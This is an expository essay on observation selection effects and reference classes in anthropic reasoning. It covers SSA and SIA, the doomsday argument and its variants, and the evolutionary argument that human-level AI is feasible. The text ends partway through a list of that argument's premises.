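# Reference classes and observation selection effects in the doomsday argument, Fermi's paradox and evolutionary arguments for easy AI

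## How a reference class enters an inference

An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because someone has to exist to collect it. We can observe the universe only from places and times that allow observers to exist, and conditions there may not be typical of the rest. The study of such biases is called anthropic reasoning, after the "anthropic principle" that the cosmologist Brandon Carter put forward in 1974. Carter later admitted that the name was unfortunate, because the subject is observers in general, not just humans.

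To correct for an observation selection effect, we have to choose a reference class, which is the set of observers we compare ourselves with. We then reason as if we were a random member of that set. This choice is easy to overlook, but we can't judge whether our situation is typical without it. The class might include all humans, all intelligent beings anywhere, or only people who live before their species spreads through space. It might even include apes or computers. Two people who agree on the physical facts can reach very different conclusions if they choose different classes. The choice matters a great deal in the doomsday argument, Fermi's paradox and evolutionary arguments for easy AI.

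The doomsday argument uses our place in the order of human births to estimate how many humans will ever live. If the total will be hundreds of trillions, we come very early, but if humanity dies out fairly soon, our place is unremarkable. According to the argument, our place therefore favours the smaller total. Carter thought of the argument first but never published on it, and the philosopher John Leslie brought it into print.

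The evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence relies on an estimate of how hard it is for evolution to produce intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, among others, have reasoned that because a blind process produced human minds, engineers can probably build equally capable machines before too long. Shulman and Bostrom object in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced intelligence in its own case, however rarely that happens.

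The argument from Fermi's paradox concerns how likely a civilisation is to last. We see no sign of extraterrestrial civilisations, so one or more of the steps from lifeless matter to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must be very improbable. These improbable steps are together called the Great Filter. Our prospects may be good if we have already passed most of the filter, but if most of it is still ahead, civilisations like ours seldom survive long enough to spread.

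### Nets and observers

Some familiar selection effects have nothing to do with the existence of observers. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the opening chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom 2002), takes an example from the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish in a pond, using a net that small fish slip through. All the fish caught are longer than six inches, but this is not good evidence that the pond has no small fish, because the net would have missed them.

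Bayes' rule makes it possible to say exactly what the net does. For two rival hypotheses, A and B, the rule in its odds form is:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood under A ÷ likelihood under B)

The prior odds are the odds on hypothesis A against hypothesis B before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. Suppose A is the hypothesis that no fish in a pond is shorter than six inches, B is the hypothesis that half of them are, and a net catches a hundred fish, none shorter than six inches. If the net catches fish of every size equally easily, the catch has a probability of 1 under A and about 1 in 10^30 (one half to the hundredth power) under B, so the odds on A rise by a factor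 of about 10^30. If the net lets every fish shorter than six inches through, the catch has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the odds do not change.

The rule only adjusts prior odds, so the final probability still depends on them. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of the same book, Bostrom answers the many critics who have taken the doomsday argument for a prediction that the end is near. He replies that the argument, if sound, raises the probability of early extinction above whatever the ordinary evidence about wars, germs and meteors supports.

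The requirement that an observer exist filters evidence as the net does. We would find that intelligent life evolved on our planet whether it evolves on most Earth-like planets or on one in a billion, provided there are enough planets for it to happen somewhere, because we could not have been looking from a planet where it didn't. A larger sample of the same kind would not help. Bostrom imagines asking every intelligent species in the cosmos, by telepathy, whether intelligence had evolved on its planet. All of them would answer yes, and we would learn nothing about how easily it happens unless we knew how many had answered or how many planets there were. The proviso about enough planets matters because a hypothesis on which intelligence would probably have arisen nowhere gives a low probability to there being any observations, and so loses support.

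### The Self-Sampling Assumption

A fisherman can measure the mesh of his net to learn how it selects fish, but nobody can inspect the process that made him this observer and not another, and very likely there was no such process. The likelihoods therefore have to come from a rule of reasoning. Bostrom defends the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the actual observers in your reference class.

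*Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* defends the assumption with simple cases. In one, the world consists of a dungeon with a hundred cells and one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who knows this but cannot see the outside of his cell should give blue a probability of 90 per cent. If all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety of them win. This holds whether somebody shuffled the prisoners among the cells or they have always been there, provided they know nothing about their history that bears on the colour. Leslie's emerald example extends the reasoning to people in different centuries. Three people receive an emerald in one century, and five thousand others receive one in a much later century. If you hold an emerald and do not know which century you live in, you should bet on the later one, because if everyone does so,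 five thousand win and three lose. People who never live at the same time can therefore belong to the same reference class.

The rule gives a formula for the likelihood. Let r be the number of members the reference class has if a hypothesis is true, and let n be the number of those members who have exactly your evidence. Then:

likelihood under SSA = n ÷ r

A reference class enters an inference through the share of its members who are in your position. *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022) calculates this share by counting observer-moments instead of whole observers, a refinement Bostrom also adopts. An observer-moment is a brief stretch of one observer's experience, so ten minutes of a person's life contain ten times as many as one minute. Counting observer-moments lets the same rule cover someone who has lost track of the day and someone who has forgotten which of several people he is.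 In the cases below, everyone has equally many moments, so counting people is enough.

In many problems the choice of reference class doesn't affect the answer. Suppose polar bears occupy ten of the dungeon's blue cells. A human prisoner knows he isn't a bear, and 80 of the 90 humans are in blue cells, so he gives blue a probability of 80/90 whether or not he counts bears in his class. The choice begins to matter when rival hypotheses imply different numbers of observers. In Bostrom's example, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates a black-bearded man in Room 1 whichever way the coin lands. If it lands heads, the machine also puts something in Room 2. You find that you are the man in Room 1. If the machine's second creation is a white-bearded man, you are one of two members of the class on heads and the only member on tails. The likelihood of being the man in Room 1 is then 1/2 on heads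 and 1 on tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. If the machine puts a rock in Room 2 instead, the rock is outside the class, so both likelihoods are 1 and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

Your belief about the coin therefore depends on whether the reference class includes a thing in another room that you know you are not. Rocks clearly do not belong, since nobody could be unsure whether he is a rock. Bostrom finds it much harder to say whether to include a gifted chimpanzee, a Neanderthal, a person who has never heard of the problem, or a superintelligent computer. In *Anthropic Principles* he argues that membership depends on being an intelligent observer, and that such an observer need not be carbon-based or even alive.

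### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom use a case in which the numbers are larger and all the candidates are people. God tosses a fair coin. He creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a room. The rooms are numbered consecutively from 1, and nobody can see or speak to anyone else. You know all this, and then you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How probable is heads?

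Suppose first that everyone God creates belongs to the class. Before the discovery, everyone in the class has the same evidence as you whichever way the coin fell, so both likelihoods are 1 and the probability of heads is 1/2. After the discovery, 10 out of 10 people in the class share your evidence if the coin fell heads, and 10 out of 1,000 do if it fell tails, so the likelihood ratio is 100 to 1. Since the prior odds were even, the posterior odds are also 100 to 1, and the probability of heads is 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

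Suppose instead that the class contains only people who have discovered that they are in rooms 1 to 10. The class then has ten members whether the coin lands heads or tails, and all of them share your evidence. The likelihood of that evidence is 10/10 in both cases, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

Classes of intermediate size give intermediate answers. If the class includes everyone in rooms 1 to k, where k is at least 10 and at most 1,000, the probability of heads is k ÷ (k + 10). A class that stops at room 20 gives 2/3, and one that stops at room 100 gives 10/11. You know the same things about the coin, the rooms and yourself in every case.

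The narrowest class gives an implausible answer in Carlsmith's variant of the coin case, though it may look safe because it leaves the odds of the coin toss unchanged. God creates ten people however the coin falls. On heads, one of them gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones, while on tails all ten get red. You see that your jacket is red. This seems to be clear evidence for tails, because red jackets are ten times as common there, and the probability of heads should fall to 1/11. A class that includes all ten people gives that answer. But if the class contains only people who see what you see, everyone in it has a red jacket on both outcomes, so your jacket is no evidence for either. Carlsmith considers this a failure of elementary Bayesian reasoning, and it is hard to disagree, although a few philosophers accept the result. Someone who uses SSA therefore needs a class wider than "people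 exactly like me now" and a reason for choosing one width over another.

### Adding the Self-Indication Assumption

One way to make the width of the reference class irrelevant is to adopt the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA). Under SIA, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers who could be you. Authors usually add it to SSA, and "SIA" here means the combination.

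In God's Coin Toss, SIA changes your odds before you know anything about your room. A thousand people are in your position on tails and ten on heads, so you should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads just because you are in a room. You then learn that your room is one of the first ten, which is 100 times as probable on heads as on tails. The two factors cancel, and the odds are even again.

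| Rule and class | Probability of heads before you learn about your room | Probability of heads after you learn it is one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, everyone in the class | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA, only people who know they are in rooms 1 to 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The cancellation is general, and a line of algebra shows why. Take a hypothesis with a prior probability p. In the first step, SIA multiplies p by r, the size of the class, on the ground that a larger class offers more chances for you to exist. In the second step, SSA multiplies the result by the likelihood n ÷ r:

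p × r × (n ÷ r) = p × n

The size of the class cancels out, because the first step multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the number of observers in the class and the second divides it by the same number. After rescaling so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to 1, each depends only on the hypothesis's prior and the number of observers who have your evidence. With everyone in the class, tails gets 1,000 × 10/1,000 = 10, and heads gets 10 × 10/10 = 10. With a class that stops at room 100, tails still gets 100 × 10/100 = 10.

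This works only if the class contains everyone whose situation you cannot tell from your own. If it leaves some of them out, the n in the formula counts only those who remain, and the result again depends on the choice of class. For example, before you know your room number, all thousand people on tails are indistinguishable from you. A class of people in rooms 1 to 10 would omit 990 of them, so heads and tails would each get a weight of 10, and the 100 to 1 preference for tails would disappear.

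Carlsmith, who favours SIA, thinks that the two-step version makes it look less appealing than it is. He prefers to define the rule directly as multiplying each prior by n, which gives the same results without mentioning a reference class. He concedes that neither rule has a convincing explanation of why it should lead to the truth. SIA can be pictured as God drawing people from a hat that holds an enormous number of possible people in your situation, so that more draws give you a better chance of being picked. The picture for SSA is that you would have existed in any world that contains someone in your situation, and that God then made you a random member of some larger group. Both pictures are strange if taken literally. Shulman and Bostrom treat SSA and SIA as the two leading approaches, but there are others, such as the statistician Radford Neal's Full Non-indexical Conditioning, which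 uses only the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

In Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA, physicists have narrowed their search to two theories of the cosmos, both of which describe a finite world. The world contains a trillion observers (10^12) if the first theory is true and a trillion trillion (10^24) if the second is. The physical evidence is evenly balanced, and the physicists are about to run a cheap experiment that will decide between the theories. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother. She reasons that the second theory is a trillion times as likely to be true because it has a trillion times as many observers who might be her.

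Evidence of ordinary strength would hardly change her mind. If an experiment favours the first theory by a thousand to one, she still gives odds of a billion to one on the second. Even if the evidence favours the first theory by a million to one, she gives odds of a million to one on the second. Shulman and Bostrom add a more extreme consequence of SIA. If you give any positive probability to the hypothesis that the world contains infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain of it. The physicist Ken Olum has defended SIA against objections of this kind, but Bostrom and Ćirković argue in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that his defence fails.

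Carlsmith concedes that the result is very bad but questions how much it proves, since nobody should be certain of SIA. If the physical evidence favoured the first theory, a philosopher who gave SIA 90 per cent credence and SSA 10 per cent, and weighted their verdicts accordingly, might give that theory about 10 per cent, which is much less absurd than one in a trillion.

His more important reply is that SSA leads to an equally presumptuous conclusion in a similar case. Suppose the Earth sits at the exact centre of a finite sphere of space, which is small on the first theory and vast on the second, and everyone can tell whether they live at the centre. We then know that we are not among the additional observers on the second theory. The number of observers in our position is the same on both theories, so SIA leaves the odds even and the philosopher waits for the experiment. Under SSA, with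 all observers in the reference class, our share of the class is a trillion times smaller on the second theory, so the user of SSA bets a trillion to one against the physicists, this time in favour of the smaller world.

A defender of SSA can avoid the problem by excluding the distant observers from the reference class, but then needs a reason other than disliking the answer. The Presumptuous Philosopher is therefore a serious objection to SIA but a rather weak argument for SSA, at least until someone specifies which observers belong in the class. If we replace the people who may live far away with people who may live in the future, the sphere calculation becomes the doomsday argument.

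## The doomsday argument and who counts as one of us

The doomsday argument starts from your birth rank, which is your place in the order of all human births. About 60 billion humans had lived by the beginning of this century, so your rank is roughly 60 billion.

### Leslie's calculation

Carter and Leslie's version of the argument has three steps. First, you assign prior probabilities to hypotheses about N, the number of humans who will ever live. You base these on ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and asteroids, and you ignore your birth rank. Next, you apply SSA with all humans in the reference class. If you are a random member of a class of N people, the likelihood of any particular birth rank k is 1/N, provided that N is at least k. If N is smaller than k, the likelihood is zero, because nobody has that rank. Finally, you multiply (the sign ∝ means "is proportional to"):

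posterior probability of N ∝ prior probability of N × 1/N, for N ≥ k

In *The Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom compares a total of 200 billion humans with a total of 200 trillion. Suppose you initially give the smaller total a probability of 10 per cent. Your birth rank is 1,000 times as likely if the smaller total is correct, so the odds in its favour go from 1:9 to 1,000:9, and its probability rises to 99.1 per cent.

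Someone who at first gave the smaller total a one-in-a-million chance would end up giving it only about one in a thousand, and could remain an optimist. The smaller total is also less alarming than it may sound, because the remaining 140 billion births would take a thousand years at the current rate, which the cosmologist Fergus Simpson puts at about 140 million a year in *Apocalypse Now?* (2016).

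### Gott's interval

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published his own version of the argument in 1993. He assumes only that there is nothing special about the moment at which we observe something, so that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the thing's lifetime. There is then a 95 per cent chance that we are in the middle 95 per cent of that lifetime. At the start of this middle stretch, 2.5 per cent of the lifetime is over and the future will be 39 times as long as the past. At the end, the future will be only 1/39 as long. Gott first saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was about eight years old. By his rule, there was a 95 per cent chance that it would last between 11 weeks and 312 years more, and it fell in 1989.

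Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. From this, Gott concluded with 95 per cent confidence that our species would last at least another 5,100 years and at most another 7.8 million, as Olum (2000) reports in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. Counting births makes better sense than counting years, because the population has grown and so most people so far have lived late in human history. With 60 billion past births, the same rule gives a range of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion future births.

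Unlike Leslie's version of the doomsday argument, Gott's doesn't use a prior, which Bostrom considers a serious flaw. If you belonged to a gang that had a truck full of explosives and planned to blow up Stonehenge tonight, you would not expect the stones to last another century just because they have stood for nearly four thousand years.

Gott's interval matches what Leslie's calculation gives for one prior, which assigns the same probability to every tenfold range of totals (100 billion to a trillion, a trillion to 10 trillion, and so on). With this prior and the likelihood 1/N, the chance that the total exceeds x times your birth rank is 1/x. The total therefore has a 2.5 per cent chance of exceeding 40 times your rank, which is Gott's upper limit. Anyone with better evidence about our prospects can use it in Leslie's version but not in Gott's.

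### Whether the likelihood is 1/N

Defenders of the argument usually support the likelihood of 1/N with an analogy. One urn holds ten numbered balls and another holds a million. You choose an urn by tossing a coin, draw a ball and find that it is number 7. The probability that you chose the urn with ten balls is now 99.999 per cent, because the chance of drawing number 7 is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one.

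But none of us ever knew about human history without also knowing roughly when in it we lived, so it is unclear what probabilities we would have assigned before "looking". Bostrom tries to construct a suitable situation but doesn't succeed. In his most promising attempt, you learn that our species is one of a million similar ones, so you don't know your rank among all observers. But you still know that you are about the 60 billionth member of your own species, which is what you were supposed not to know. He concludes that people who don't find 1/N intuitive are free to reject it until someone finds a better example. He defends the doomsday argument against most of its critics, but believes that it ultimately fails.

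One common criticism is that a Cro-Magnon who used the argument would have been badly wrong about the future of the species. Bostrom replies in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that a good method can mislead a few people in unusual positions. If all humans guess that they are not among the first tenth of humans, nine out of ten are right. By the same reasoning, the last person alive could infer from being last that few people had lived before her. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, accept this inference but point out that she would know much more about past populations than we know about future ones, so a factor of 1/N would affect her beliefs much less.

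### What "doom" means when the class changes

The calculation so far has counted everyone in the long future as one of us. If some of those people don't belong to the reference class, the shift is smaller. The table uses the same totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans and the same prior of 10 per cent on the smaller total.

| Members of the class if 200 trillion humans ever live | Factor in favour of the smaller total | Probability of the smaller total |
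|---|---|---|
| All 200 trillion | 1,000 | 99.1% |
| 2 trillion | 10 | about 53% |
| 200 billion | 1 | 10% |

If the reference class has 200 billion members, your birth rank is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the argument provides no evidence about how long humanity will last.

We can also widen the class to include beings who lived before us. Brewer and colleagues run the argument once for *Homo sapiens* and once for the whole genus *Homo*, which includes earlier species such as the Neanderthals. For the genus, "doom" means that no species of *Homo* is left, so our species could disappear without doom if another species of *Homo* succeeded it. Your birth rank is higher in the larger class, so the predicted future of that class is longer. The example changes only slightly. If 20 billion earlier members of the genus lived, the class has 220 billion members on one hypothesis and 200.02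 trillion on the other. The factor falls from 1,000 to about 909, and the probability of the smaller total is still 99.0 per cent.

If the class is widened to include enough other animals to add 200 trillion members on either hypothesis, the factor is only about 2, and the probability of early human extinction is 18 per cent. Extra members weaken the argument for early extinction if their number is the same on both hypotheses, but strengthen it if they exist only in the long future.

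It is harder to decide whether to count descendants who differ greatly from us. Leslie thinks that we may count people with three arms or "godlike intelligence" as human if we wish, or leave them out if we are interested only in people like ourselves. The choice matters in an example with three possible futures. In the first, humanity dies out after 200 billion births. In the second, 200 billion people like us are followed by 199.8 trillion people with greatly altered brains. In the third, 200 trillion people like us live. Suppose the prior probabilities are 10, 45 and 45 per cent. If altered people count, the argument raises the probability of the first future to 99.1 per cent. If they don't, it raises that probability to only 18 per cent, and the second future's to 82 per cent. The argument still implies that people like us will probably be few, but "doom" now includes their replacement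 by their own descendants, which many people would not regard as a disaster.

Another possible class consists of people who have considered the doomsday argument. It has had members only since the 1980s, and it would end if people lost interest in the argument, perhaps after a convincing refutation. Doom for this class therefore need not hurt anyone. The critics Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver apply a similar class to a single life. They number the minutes since you first understood that the argument could apply to your own lifespan, and claim that a believer should expect to die before finishing their article. Bostrom answers that the prior probability of dying in the next half-hour is so low that even a large shift leaves it low. He also doubts that the class should contain only moments at which someone knows about the argument, and he notes that other people's lives provide good evidence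 of how long people live.

Ćirković remarks in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* that counting observer-moments instead of people doesn't change the essential conclusion. That is correct if future people live about as long as we do. But Simpson mentions a hopeful reading of the argument, in which medicine extends lives almost indefinitely and the birth rate falls, so humanity survives for a very long time with few further births. This reading works only if we count births. Suppose 200 billion people live in total. The first 60 billion live for 80 years each, and the remaining 140 billion all live for either 80 years or 80,000. If we count people, the reference class is the same size either way, so the argument favours neither possibility. Counting observer-moments makes the class about 700 times as large when the later lives are long, so the argument counts against long lives by that factor, and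 "doom" means that little experience is still to come, however many people have it.

The class could also include observers in all civilisations. Bostrom imagines that we know of a million small civilisations, each with 200 billion people in total, and a million large ones, each with 200 trillion. We don't know which kind ours is. A random observer is 1,000 times as likely to belong to a given large civilisation as to a given small one, which is a strong reason to think ours is large. But we are among the first 200 billion members of our civilisation, and that is 1,000 times as likely if ours is small. The two factors cancel, leaving only the ordinary evidence about our own prospects. Ignoring the other civilisations violates what Bostrom calls the "no-outsider requirement", which says that nobody who belongs in the class may be left out of the calculation.

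### Universal doomsday

In Bostrom's example, we know what proportion of civilisations are small. If we don't know the proportion, our early position is evidence about it. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, call this inference "universal doomsday". They start from the theory of cosmic inflation, which they take to imply that the universe is infinite and contains civilisations of every possible lifespan. If long-lived civilisations were common, nearly all observers would live late in one of them. We don't live late in a long-lived civilisation, so such civilisations are probably rare, and ours is probably not one of them.

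This changes which dangers should worry us. A particular asteroid on course for the Earth threatens only us, and our early position gives no reason to think that such an asteroid is more likely than astronomers estimate. But if planetary systems like ours generally contain more asteroids than we have detected, civilisations everywhere end sooner. Knobe and colleagues conclude that the doomsday argument raises the probability of dangers common to civilisations, but not of dangers specific to ours. *How to Select Observers* (2020) treats doomsday and universal doomsday as two descriptions of the same effect, since we can describe any shift in our own prospects as a shift in the weights we give to different kinds of world.

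Knobe and colleagues applied Bayes' rule directly to the frequency of short-lived civilisations, which turned out to be close to 100 per cent. The economist Austin Gerig objected in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (2012) that we should instead give probabilities to theories about the frequency and update those. He then worked out the consequences with two of the original authors. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, assume that a long-lived civilisation has R times as many members as a short-lived one, and that a fraction f of civilisations are long-lived. The likelihood of finding ourselves early is then:

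likelihood = 1 ÷ (1 + f × (R − 1))

Suppose R is a million. If no civilisation is long-lived, we are certain to find ourselves in an early position. The probability falls to about 1/1,000 if one civilisation in a thousand is long-lived, and to about 1/500,000 if half are. Gerig and colleagues first treat every value of f as equally probable beforehand, which gives us an even chance of a long future. Taking our early position into account lowers that chance to about 1/ln R, or about 7 per cent. The traditional argument, starting from the same even chance, lowers it to about one in a million.

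The results differ so much because the traditional argument assumes that either everyone in our position is doomed or nobody is. If f, the fraction of civilisations that survive, can take any value, then intermediate values such as 5 per cent are possible, and our early position counts much less heavily against these than against the survival of every civilisation. Gerig and colleagues recover the traditional result by assuming that all civilisations share the same fate.

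But their milder conclusion depends on the prior. If civilisations face several independent threats, and every survival rate for each threat is equally probable, their formula puts our chance of a long future at about 1 per cent for two threats and about one in 5,000 for five, again with R at a million. They also consider an unknown number of threats, each of which half of all civilisations survive. If the probability of facing many threats falls off very steeply, as in a bell curve, our chance of a long future can still be about 2 per cent. If it falls off more gradually, the chance can be about four in a million, even though the prior chance of survival is nearly the same. Our early position is evidence for explanations on which hardly anyone survives, so the result depends heavily on the prior probability of those explanations. Nobody has good evidence about that probability, and the 7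 per cent figure is therefore better treated as an illustration than as an estimate.

Simpson also considers many civilisations, but he assumes that their populations follow a Pareto distribution rather than coming in two sizes. Many are small and a few are enormous, as with cities. With no preferred scale for the smallest civilisation, the probability that ours will have N members in total is proportional to 1/N². The median forecast is that about as many people will live in the future as have lived so far. Simpson takes the number so far to be about 100 billion, allows it to be wrong by a factor of three, and assumes a constant birth rate. He gets a 13 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, an annual risk of about 0.2 per cent, and a median survival time of about 700 more years.

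These numbers look more precise than they are, because they are calculated without information about any actual threat. A world that had just abolished nuclear weapons and a world on the edge of nuclear war would get the same forecast if they had the same birth rank and birth rate. Simpson compares his figure with a survey by Sandberg and Bostrom that put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, but a rough match with other people's guesses does little to confirm the method.

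### Leslie and Bostrom on the choice of class

Critics suspect that, because there are so many possible reference classes, people can use the argument to prove whatever they like. Leslie replies that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on" the choice of class. He says that the next few centuries would be heavily populated if all went well, and that machines with human thought processes, which would raise doubts about who is human, are unlikely to appear in that time. The argument could therefore be a warning about those centuries whichever class we choose. Bostrom objects that many people who have studied the matter expect such machines much sooner.

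Leslie's main reply is that different reference classes suit different questions. Suppose an urn holds numbered balls of various colours, and you want to know how many are red. The boundary between red and orange may be unclear, but you can set it where you like, check whether the ball you drew falls inside it, and estimate how many such balls there are. In the same way, we could ask how many two-armed humans there will be, or how many humans of any shape.

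Simpson defends a similar view with geography. If you knew how many people were born south of your birthplace but nothing about the people to the north, you could use your position to estimate the number of people in your town, country or continent. Making one estimate wouldn't invalidate the others. He also warns against choosing a boundary just because it is close. If you live just north of the Mediterranean, the small number of people between you and the sea does not show that few people live further north. Likewise, the relatively small number of people born since the invention of nuclear weapons is not a reason to predict an early end for humanity.

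Bostrom's reply to Leslie concerns cases in which two classes will end together. Suppose you are sure that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out at the same time as humanity, and you give a 25 per cent chance to this happening before 2100. To put numbers on his example, suppose 70 billion humans will have lived by then, 10 billion of whom knew about Crick and Watson. If humanity survives, another 930 billion people will live, all of whom will know. The probability of extinction before 2100 then rises from 25 to 83 per cent if the reference class is all humans, but to 97 per cent if it is only people who know about the discovery, even though you are sure that both classes will end together.

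Leslie, following Carter, suggests adjusting the prior to prevent absurd results from a narrow class. For example, if you count only people born in the same week as you or later, you are extremely early in the class, but the prior probability that humanity would end that week was tiny. This adjustment makes the results somewhat less alarming, but it can't fix the DNA example, because the prior there is 25 per cent whichever class you use, and any other prior would also lead to two different answers.

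Bostrom concludes that a person can't use several reference classes at once for the same inference without contradicting himself. The class can't be so wide that it includes rocks, or so narrow that it excludes everyone born before you. Many classes remain between these limits, and Bostrom accepts that choosing among them is partly subjective. Brewer and colleagues argue instead that the class makes no difference to substantive conclusions if it is large enough for the question, because a different class only divides the same proportions in another way. Their account works well for questions about the relative sizes of groups, but less well for the DNA example, where both classes seem large enough and the date of extinction is the same for both.

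### Counting possible people

The best-known rebuttal, which the philosopher Dennis Dieks proposed in 1992 and Olum developed, adds SIA. In the main example, the smaller total starts with a probability of 10 per cent. SIA lowers this to about 0.01 per cent before you consider your birth rank. Your rank then favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, which returns the probability to 10 per cent, just as the two factors cancelled in God's Coin Toss. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* calls this a "double shift". SIA also undoes universal doomsday, since a universe of long-lived civilisations contains more people. *Universal Doomsday* notes that its three authors disagree about SIA and sets it aside for its calculations.

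Simpson denies that SIA helps. He argues that a large total number of observers could consist of many small civilisations just as well as a few large ones, so a preference for more observers has no bearing on the size of ours. This holds only if the total number of observers is independent of how large civilisations tend to be. If instead the number of civilisations is independent of their size, perhaps because it depends on the number of habitable planets, then larger civilisations mean more observers and SIA cancels the doomsday shift. The second assumption seems more natural, since planets form long before anyone lives on them.

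Olum supports SIA with two versions of God's Coin Toss. In both, an experimenter puts people in the rooms, ten on heads and a thousand on tails. In the "random" version, she draws them from a very large pool of volunteers, so being drawn is strong evidence for tails. In the "guaranteed" version, she includes you whatever happens, so your presence is not evidence either way, and a low room number then favours heads. Olum thinks that our existence resembles the random version, because everyone in that experiment can reason in the same way, whereas the guaranteed version gives one person a privilege that most of the others cannot share. A critic can answer that there was no pool of people waiting to be born. Olum has a good case against assuming that each of us was bound to exist, but that does not show that existing is like being drawn from a pool.

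He also points out an odd jump in the results of SSA. Suppose God creates ten billion people on tails and some smaller number on heads. If the number on heads is a million, a thousand or one, and you know nothing about your position, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2. If the number is zero, the probability drops to 0, because you could not exist on heads. Under SIA, the probability of heads declines smoothly as the number of people created on heads falls.

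A further objection comes from cases that seem to give us control over nature. Suppose a nearby star has a 90 per cent chance of exploding, which would cause great damage but leave survivors. We firmly resolve that if it explodes, we will colonise space and increase the number of people who ever live by a factor of 1,000. An explosion would then make us extraordinarily early among all the people who ever live. The doomsday reasoning therefore lowers the probability of an explosion from 90 per cent to less than 1 per cent, even if the star has already exploded and its light hasn't reached us. Olum considers this result ridiculous and prefers to reject the reasoning.

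Ćirković answers that influence on the past is paradoxical only if someone could use it to prevent its own cause, as a time traveller might by killing an ancestor. That cannot happen with the star. He adds that the probabilities measure our ignorance, not a physical tendency of the star to explode, so they can depend on our plans without contradiction. This makes the doomsday reasoning consistent but hardly believable. An astronomer who had measured the star carefully would have no reason to change her estimate because a government had passed a resolution about space colonies.

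Ćirković also regards SIA as an ad hoc assumption with strange consequences of its own. Like Bostrom, he gives great weight to the Presumptuous Philosopher, but he also tries to use cosmology as direct evidence against SIA. Observations suggest that our universe has an event horizon, a boundary beyond which events can never affect us. If only observers inside the horizon count, SIA should have led us to expect no horizon, because a horizon limits their number. But a supporter of SIA has no obvious reason to exclude the observers beyond it.

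*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* takes the opposite side, arguing that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions. Brewer and colleagues reject SIA on its own and accept the doomsday shift. Their rule accounts for both your existence and your selection from the class. If your description initially leaves out your birth rank, a total of N people gives you N chances to exist, which contributes a factor of N. Your selection from among those N people contributes 1/N, and your particular rank contributes another 1/N, leaving a single factor of 1/N. A supporter of SIA would say that you aren't selected again once you exist, and without the selection factor the doomsday shift disappears.

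## The argument that AI is feasible because evolution produced intelligence

The dispute over SIA also affects the evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence (AI). According to this argument, evolution produced intelligence without foresight, which is evidence that engineers can produce it too.

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects were proof that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane, and intelligent animals are proof that physical systems can think. He concluded that if something evolved naturally, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult. He also claimed the reverse, that we shouldn't expect to find anything in nature that our technology couldn't build, but this can't be right, because engineers in 1976 couldn't build a bee.

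Moravec thought the main obstacle was slow hardware. He estimated that computers were then between 100,000 and a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as seeing, and that engineers could close the gap in ten years. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a reply to a related essay of his, objects that existing AI ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power.

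Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduces the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, we can produce AI before long, by which he means within centuries. He admits that a critic could object that evolution needed enormous luck. He therefore adds to both premises that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which excludes extraordinary luck as well as supernatural help. This makes the second premise more plausible, but the first now assumes that there was no such luck. Chalmers still finds the first premise plausible, but an observation selection effect could hide such luck from us.

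The comparison with flight fails for the same reason. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* uses sonar as an example. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on our planet, so the existence of bats is good evidence that it isn't. The same reasoning applies to flight, because we could have existed on a planet where nothing flew. But intelligent creatures will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so its evolution on ours is not the same kind of evidence.

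### Two versions with a shared premise

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument. The argument from problem difficulty uses evolution only as evidence of how hard the problem is:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If this is non-hard for evolution, building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
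4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms proposes to repeat evolution inside a computer. A genetic algorithm makes random changes to a population of programs, keeps the ones that do best on some test, and repeats the process many times. This version keeps premises 1 and 2 but replaces the others with a claim about hardware:

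5. Before long, computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms to match, on a human timescale, all the natural selection that led to our intelligence.

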